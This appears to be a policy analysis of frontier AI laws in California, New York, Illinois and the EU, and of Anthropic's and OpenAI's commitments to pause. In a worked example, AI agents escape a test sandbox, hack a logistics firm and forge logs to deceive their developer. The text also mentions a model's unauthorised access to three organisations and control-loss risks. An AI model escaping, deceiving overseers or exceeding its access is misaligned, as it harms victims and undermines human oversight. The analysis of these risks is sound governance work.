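A company can score differently on two scorecards even when both are factually accurate. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade in its index. It praised the company for publishing the rules its models should follow and the standing instructions it gives them.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a separate transparency index, gave Anthropic zero on one of its questions about training data. Stanford had asked for the five largest public datasets used to train the model, and Anthropic replied that this information was proprietary. Anthropic described its sources only in general terms, such as crawled public web pages, licensed data and text written by other models.

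The institute mainly rewarded openness about how Anthropic wants its models to behave, while Stanford asked what the company used to build them. The institute's grade is more useful to a customer who wants to know whether Claude broke its published rules. A biologist who wants to know whether the training data included dangerous virology papers will learn more from Stanford's score of zero, and an average of the two grades would help neither reader.

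## What does the law require of developers?

Much of what the scorecards grade began as voluntary disclosure, but four laws now make part of it compulsory. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the European Union's regulator gained the power to punish breaches of the EU's law in August 2026. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Which developers the laws cover

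The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

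Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the current number of models this large at a handful and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws reach any company whose models people in those states can use, so it matters little where the developer is based. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

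Under the revenue test, however, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell can train a frontier model without counting as large. It has to publish basic facts about any model it releases and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. All three laws also reserve their main fines for large developers, so a small one that hides an incident breaks the law without facing those fines.

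The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models and adds duties for the most advanced ones. *Only the US can make us ready for AGI*, by the forecasting group AI Futures, explains that a model is presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, unless its developer persuades the regulator that the model is behind the frontier. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply, and developers who don't follow it must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. All the leading American developers except Meta said they would follow the Code.

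### What large developers must do

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. With each new model it releases, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

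The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This may be one of its most useful rules, because it applies to reassuring blog posts as well as to the framework.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it.

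The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's publication duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. But New York also creates a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts with the office. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York's requirements could become stricter without another vote in the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

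California has special whistleblower protections, mainly for employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the employee who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer who maintains a software store and happens to notice agents misusing it might fall outside these special rules, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

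The European Code has more substantive requirements. According to AI Futures, a developer must write detailed scenarios for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must have qualified independent evaluators test each frontier model before release and send its results to the European Commission's AI Office within three weeks of deployment. It must also forecast when its models will reach the next risk tier.

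| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Main documents | Public framework; report with each release | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in New York, plus an audit report | Framework and model reports for the AI Office; public summary of training content |
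| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Within days, under the Code |
| Security of weights | Describe and follow own practices | Same | Same | Protect against at least non-state attackers and insiders |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and anonymous channel | No provision in the Act | Protection and anonymous channel | Reporting tool run by the AI Office |
| Internal use | Risk summaries, normally quarterly | Same | Same | Reports depend mainly on release in the EU |
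| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office | Attorney General and the state emergency agency | AI Office |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states carries a fine of at most $1 million. New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 a day for operating without the required statement, or $365,000 a year. These sums would hardly affect a decision to launch a profitable model. A lawsuit by an attorney general could have more effect, because it could force internal records to be made public.

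### The audit in Illinois

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

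The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This is a clear improvement on voluntary assessments, in which the developer decides what outsiders may see.

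But the auditor checks compliance with the statute, which mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework. A developer that promised only one easy test before internal use, and ran it every time, could receive a clean report. The developer also chooses its auditor. It would help if Illinois published why auditors resign or lose the contract, because a developer could otherwise quietly replace a demanding auditor.

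### Enforcement so far

The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a developer's practices with the company. If these fail, the AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, impose fines, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.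 The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), so it had fined nobody over these incidents.

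The cases may depend on whether the Act applies. Euronews (2026) asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts models developed purely for research, an exemption that might cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. A ruling that the Act does not cover tests would exclude some of the most dangerous work.

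The AI Office also has limited resources. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

In the United States, the federal government has relied on executive action, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The state laws let a developer publish its risk summary on launch day without waiting for an official to read it. A federal process reported in August 2026 would add a review of models' cyber risks before release. State law remains open to challenge. A federal executive order targets state AI rules that conflict with national policy, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order doesn't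 override them by itself. That would take further action by an agency or a court.

### How OpenAI turns duties into a document

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The document applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the company's obligations under SB 53 and the European Code. It also covers matters that regulators ask about, such as model reports and incident response.

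The law influenced the choice of risks in OpenAI's announcement. The announcement names the same four risks as the Code, including manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track. It leaves out AI self-improvement, which the framework does track.

The two regimes also set different thresholds for severity. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would exceed that threshold but fall far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company that relabelled its old framework could therefore miss risks that the law requires it to address.

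Having two documents also makes it unclear which of OpenAI's promises are legally enforceable. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework". If only the Governance Framework counts, OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model may not be enforceable unless the Governance Framework repeats it. But the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that both documents bind the company. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating which promises it considers legally binding.

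### A worked example: an escape during testing

Suppose a large developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model in March 2027. Its agents escape from their sandbox, break into a logistics company and destroy its booking system, causing $40 million in damage. Nobody is hurt. The developer works out what happened at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March.

All three states require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same way. It means one of four things:

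1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as defined above, materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out that behaviour don't count.

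Nobody was injured, and $40 million is far below $1 billion, so only deception could make the incident reportable. If the agents used a software flaw and wrote openly about their plan, they probably deceived nobody, and the developer would not have to tell any of the states. If they forged log entries to hide their traffic, the developer probably would have to report it, provided the forgery showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests would not apply, because the developer was testing for hacking, not deception.

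Assume the agents did forge the logs and the developer already knows it. The reports are then due as follows:

| Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New York: the office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March |
| Illinois: the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March |
| California: the Office of Emergency Services | Thursday 18 March |
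| EU: the AI Office and relevant national authorities | Within days, if the Act applies |

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, so postponing a formal decision doesn't extend the deadline. The European entry depends on the unresolved question about tests. A developer that sells other models in Europe would be wise to notify the AI Office anyway, since a late report would look much worse than an unnecessary one.

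All three states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If the agents had disabled a hospital's systems without deceiving anyone, and no patient had yet been harmed, the rule would not clearly require a warning.

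None of the three statutes requires the developer to inform the logistics company, even though the company could act on the information soonest, by changing passwords and looking for programs the agents left behind. Data-breach laws or contracts may require the developer to do so.

The narrow definition is meant to keep officials from receiving thousands of reports about minor misbehaviour. But it also excludes the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody is injured, when a warning is much less useful. The whistleblower provisions in the same California bill use a better, broader definition that includes thefts causing property damage. AI Futures reports that the European Code requires developers to disclose within days if hackers steal a model or a model escapes on its own.

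### Flexible frameworks or fixed standards

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures it requires. Developers must explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but they choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

Holding developers to their own frameworks can put the more careful company at a disadvantage. A developer that promises 500 hours of expert attacks on its safeguards before each launch, but manages only 400, has broken its framework and risks a fine. One that promises "appropriate testing" and does 20 hours has probably complied, so company lawyers will prefer vague promises.

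There is still a good argument for flexibility, since a statute that named particular tests would require companies to keep running them even after models had saturated them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Politics also mattered. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing and imposed strict liability, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. California's governor vetoed it, so SB 53 has had more effect despite being weaker.

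The case for fixed standards is that disclosure alone doesn't stop a company from taking a risk that falls mainly on other people. A developer can truthfully disclose that its security is weak, or lower a threshold and publish its reasons within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk.

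The European Code requires evaluations and risk estimates to be at least "state-of-the-art". When one company develops a better test, the AI Office can expect its rivals to match it. This avoids writing today's methods into law, but it depends on someone in the industry continuing to improve them. If the leading developers all relaxed their practices, the standard could fall.

The Code sets a minimum level of security, which AI Futures equates roughly with RAND's SL3. That minimum covers insiders, but Anthropic's security standard still excluded sophisticated insiders in February 2026. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask Anthropic how it reconciles the two.

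Lawmakers could set more requirements of this kind without prescribing which tests developers run. Duties to report stolen weights within 72 hours, to warn victims and to withstand a named class of attacker will not become obsolete as models improve. Lawmakers could leave capability tests and safeguard design to developers and have an auditor judge whether each choice was adequate. The Illinois audit does not yet require this judgment.

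European regulators have less leverage over models used only internally, because that leverage depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. AI Futures expects developers to keep more of their best models in-house as AI speeds up research, which would leave the AI Office with fewer reports and less to threaten developers with. The American states' quarterly summaries don't depend on a release, so they could become the more important source of information. How useful they are will depend on whether the agencies receiving them employ anyone who can spot what is missing.

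## Should a developer accept limits that its rivals do not?

Because American law mostly holds each developer to its own framework, a careful company can face tighter limits than its rivals. If it stops work on a dangerous model, a less careful company may soon build a similar one and take the lead. But a company that promises to stop only if its rivals do has promised very little, since at least one of them will usually carry on. Anthropic has tried both approaches, first promising to stop even if its rivals did not, then withdrawing that promise.

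### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place or stop work. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, defined levels 2 and 3 in detail, and left the later ones largely open until it knew more about the models that would need them.

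The last policy of this kind, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), explains what stopping would have involved. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until level 3 security was in place. Anthropic promised to write procedures for such a pause and practise them.

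A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so endangered the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. This exception had become broader since 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version limited it to an "extreme emergency".

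### What version 3.0 gave up and gained

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this design with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will promote the recommendations but won't commit to following them on its own.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
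|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Use an equivalent substitute, or withdraw the model, delete its weights and pause training | Decide case by case and explain the decision in a risk report |
| Security against state attackers | Required once AI dramatically accelerates AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Preparing for a training pause | Written procedures and exercises | Not mentioned |
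| Board and Trust | Informed before the company goes ahead | Informed after the decision, but must approve if rivals' risks are a major reason for it |
| Assessing risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report every three to six months on overall risk, including from some internal models |
| Planning future safeguards | Later levels largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals, which are not binding |

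Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and gave up promises about the future. As Williams and Freund describe it, the old policy began with strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if its rivals were lax, while the new one begins with modest requirements that the company will tighten if its rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past its threshold for automated research, and clearly no competitor is close to having one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several rivals are close behind and outsiders can't tell how good their safeguards are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often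 lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes slightly further and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Because this is a statement of intent, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Does stopping alone make the world safer?

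Anthropic argues mainly that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

This argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A criminal needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so a second one adds less danger. But every company that runs powerful agents is a separate source of accidents. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe through their own agents. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If one developer stops and the other four continue, the chance falls to 7.8%.

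In this example, the pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the risk from each remaining developer above about 2.5%. That could happen if they rushed to win the paused company's customers, or if its safety research had been making their systems safer too. But it isn't obvious that one company's pause would raise the risk from each of the others by a quarter, and a pause of a few weeks would be much less likely to do so than one of several years.

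Anthropic also gave practical reasons for the change. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. As an example, it cited RAND's 2024 finding that SL5 security was not yet possible. That finding is a good reason not to promise SL5 by a fixed date, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, which existed for cases where the safeguards weren't ready.

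### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier advised AI companies to discuss in advance when they would stop, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, in his personal view, the old promise was distorting the company's judgement. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a very damaging pause or slowdown, so staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

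The new policy should have relieved this pressure, but Anthropic's August risk report suggests it did so only partly. The estimate of AI's effect on the pace of research was very close to the threshold, and the public version of the report presented it as a negative result, even though crossing the threshold would no longer have triggered an automatic pause. A company may still prefer to be below a threshold because crossing it brings bad publicity and awkward questions.

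Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't persuade anyone else that it is high. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025 because its argument that the risk was low had become too weak. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing in this position would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. This is a convincing objection to pausing to warn others, but a company may also pause to fix its own model, which doesn't require convincing anyone else.

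He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a runner aiming for a personal best instead of a world record. The roadmap offers some evidence that this works. By April, Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. In October, it completed its automated search for weaknesses nearly three months early, although in February it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. But work on isolated networks fell behind schedule. The goals Anthropic met also didn't require it to hold back a model, so meeting them doesn't show that a roadmap would make it do so.

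### Was it ever a commitment?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the old policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. The 2023 announcement, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if its rivals did not.

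Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, went further and wrote that he had been right to call the policy "empty". A reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so beforehand. "Empty" is also too strong. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the old policy, because it gave busy teams across the company a shared goal. A promise can be useful in this way even if the company never intends to do everything that keeping it would require.

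The critics' case is stronger on the promise to stop. In February 2026, no published finding required Anthropic to pause. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower of its two research thresholds. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument and security that the company already had. But according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the necessary protection by then without a pause or something equally disruptive.

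Version 2.2 required protection against theft by states at the higher research threshold, which was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. By the autumn, METR's estimated range for the pace at Anthropic included a doubling. The old rule might therefore have forced Anthropic, before the end of 2026, either to stop or to announce that it was using its exception. The company withdrew the promise shortly before it could have taken effect.

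### A mixed verdict from two researchers

Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but wrote in a personal capacity. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They prefer the last because a false promise misleads people and the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added.

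They also identify a real loss. A pause by Anthropic would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, and reporting a high risk while still selling the product won't have the same effect. They propose some easy promises that Anthropic could make whatever its rivals do, such as minimum spending on its roadmap goals and board approval for any model above a certain capability. They add that if competition really is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

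Their three options do not include a promise to pause alone for a limited time. A company could commit to a delay of up to three months, for example, and then decide whether to extend it based on what its rivals had done. The company would give up far less than in an open-ended pause, so outsiders would have more reason to believe the promise.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI has kept its fixed requirements for dangerous models, but OpenAI may adjust them if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attaches four conditions:

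1. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in two ways. OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also remain more careful than the rival, which Anthropic did not promise. But Anthropic committed to seeking government action, and OpenAI's conditions include no similar commitment.

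The requirement to be more protective than the rival is a weak constraint if the rival is very careless. If the rival spent 20 hours attacking its own safeguards before a launch, OpenAI could cut its testing from 500 hours to 25 and still meet that condition. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that limit. The clause would be safer if an outside assessor confirmed the third condition and if OpenAI applied the clause only to misuse. A rival's weak safeguards may make OpenAI's refusals less valuable, but they don't justify supervising its own agents less closely.

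### Two companies that held back

OpenAI launched Astra soon after its August 2026 slowdown, so the delay did not stop it from competing. This is evidence against the claim that any pause would ruin a developer's business, though we can infer little from it about a year-long pause.

The slowdown did little to make other developers stop. Anthropic reportedly believed its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary, and no comparable announcement followed for three months. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory.

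*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. This counts against the assumption that investors will always punish a delay. But one market reaction doesn't prove that restraint is profitable, and investors may simply have concluded that the company had a very powerful model.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the measure as a pause in general release. Such a pause protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't by itself prevent harm from models that staff use inside the company. OpenAI's pause was more demanding in this respect because it interrupted training.

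In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Neither case strictly proves him wrong. OpenAI acted after a serious breach and alarming test results, and its framework did not clearly require the pause. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not yet turned the delay into a rule. Both companies showed they could hold back alone, but outsiders can't rely on them to do it again.

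### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race between AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. They therefore have a reason to make a deal, provided each can check that the other is keeping it.

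Karnofsky doubted in February that the comparison fitted, because he thought some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause purely as an opportunity. Five months later, staff from several of these companies signed a public letter asking for help to slow down together.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need to buy time, it argues, but "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

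*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. The signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of safety Saachi Jain, Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, while xAI was notably absent.

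The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, which helped people with very different views sign it. One OpenAI employee wanted the option of an indefinite ban on AI development, while another opposed stopping at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too mild. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was 2–20% or 90%. The companies also gave up much less by signing than they would have by pausing. Still, the endorsements make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to claim later that coordination was never a serious possibility.

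### How companies could slow down together

An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers pause together when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. It cites the strong support for such pauses in the 2023 expert survey. This is hard to coordinate because each developer has to trust the evaluation and know that the others have stopped. One OpenAI signatory of the July letter also warned that coordination between competitors raises antitrust problems.

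Anthropic's industry recommendations, under which third parties would judge each developer's safety argument, could be a starting point for a shared standard. Companies under a credible shared standard would not have to treat each other as potential thieves of model weights, which could reduce the cost of security. But the recommendations don't specify who the judges would be or what would happen to a company that failed the review.

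Voluntary standards will probably not bind the least careful developer. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* made this point about early safety frameworks, arguing that they could reduce risk but not replace regulation. In September 2026, the lead legislators behind three state AI laws asked the frontier companies to pace development together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called such initiatives "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe from the companies' race.

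Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, and alongside its November delay it urged federal pauses on AI training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. This answers part of Williams and Freund's criticism. A US law would still not cover developers abroad, and Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. The July letter therefore asks for international tools.

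### What to decide in advance

Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a unilateral pause would be justified. A prepared company would have an official version that its board approved before any valuable model was waiting for release.

Some of a developer's conditions for stopping should apply regardless of what its competitors do. If agents have escaped their limits, if someone may have stolen the weights, or if the developer can't explain what a model did, it should stop the relevant work at once. Where rival models already pose the same danger of misuse, the developer can reasonably take them into account, under conditions like OpenAI's. For safeguards that would take years to build, it could promise a delay of fixed length and state in advance what it would do if no other developer joined in.

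The conditions for resuming should be specific enough for someone else to check. A condition such as "satisfactory progress" leaves the judgment to the chief executive. A company could instead require that testers fail to repeat the original escape in a set number of varied attempts, and that an outside assessor confirm the result. If the deadline passes without this evidence, work should remain stopped until the board votes to restart it.

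Finally, the company should prepare a request for its rivals to pause as well. It should decide what evidence it could share within a few days, which officials and companies would receive it, and what it would offer in return. For example, it could offer to extend its own pause by three months if named competitors stop comparable training. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so with their permission it could confirm to each that the other had stopped, without revealing secrets. Lawyers should check the plan against competition law beforehand. Karnofsky observes that the leader of a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw, so the company should make its offer while it is ahead.
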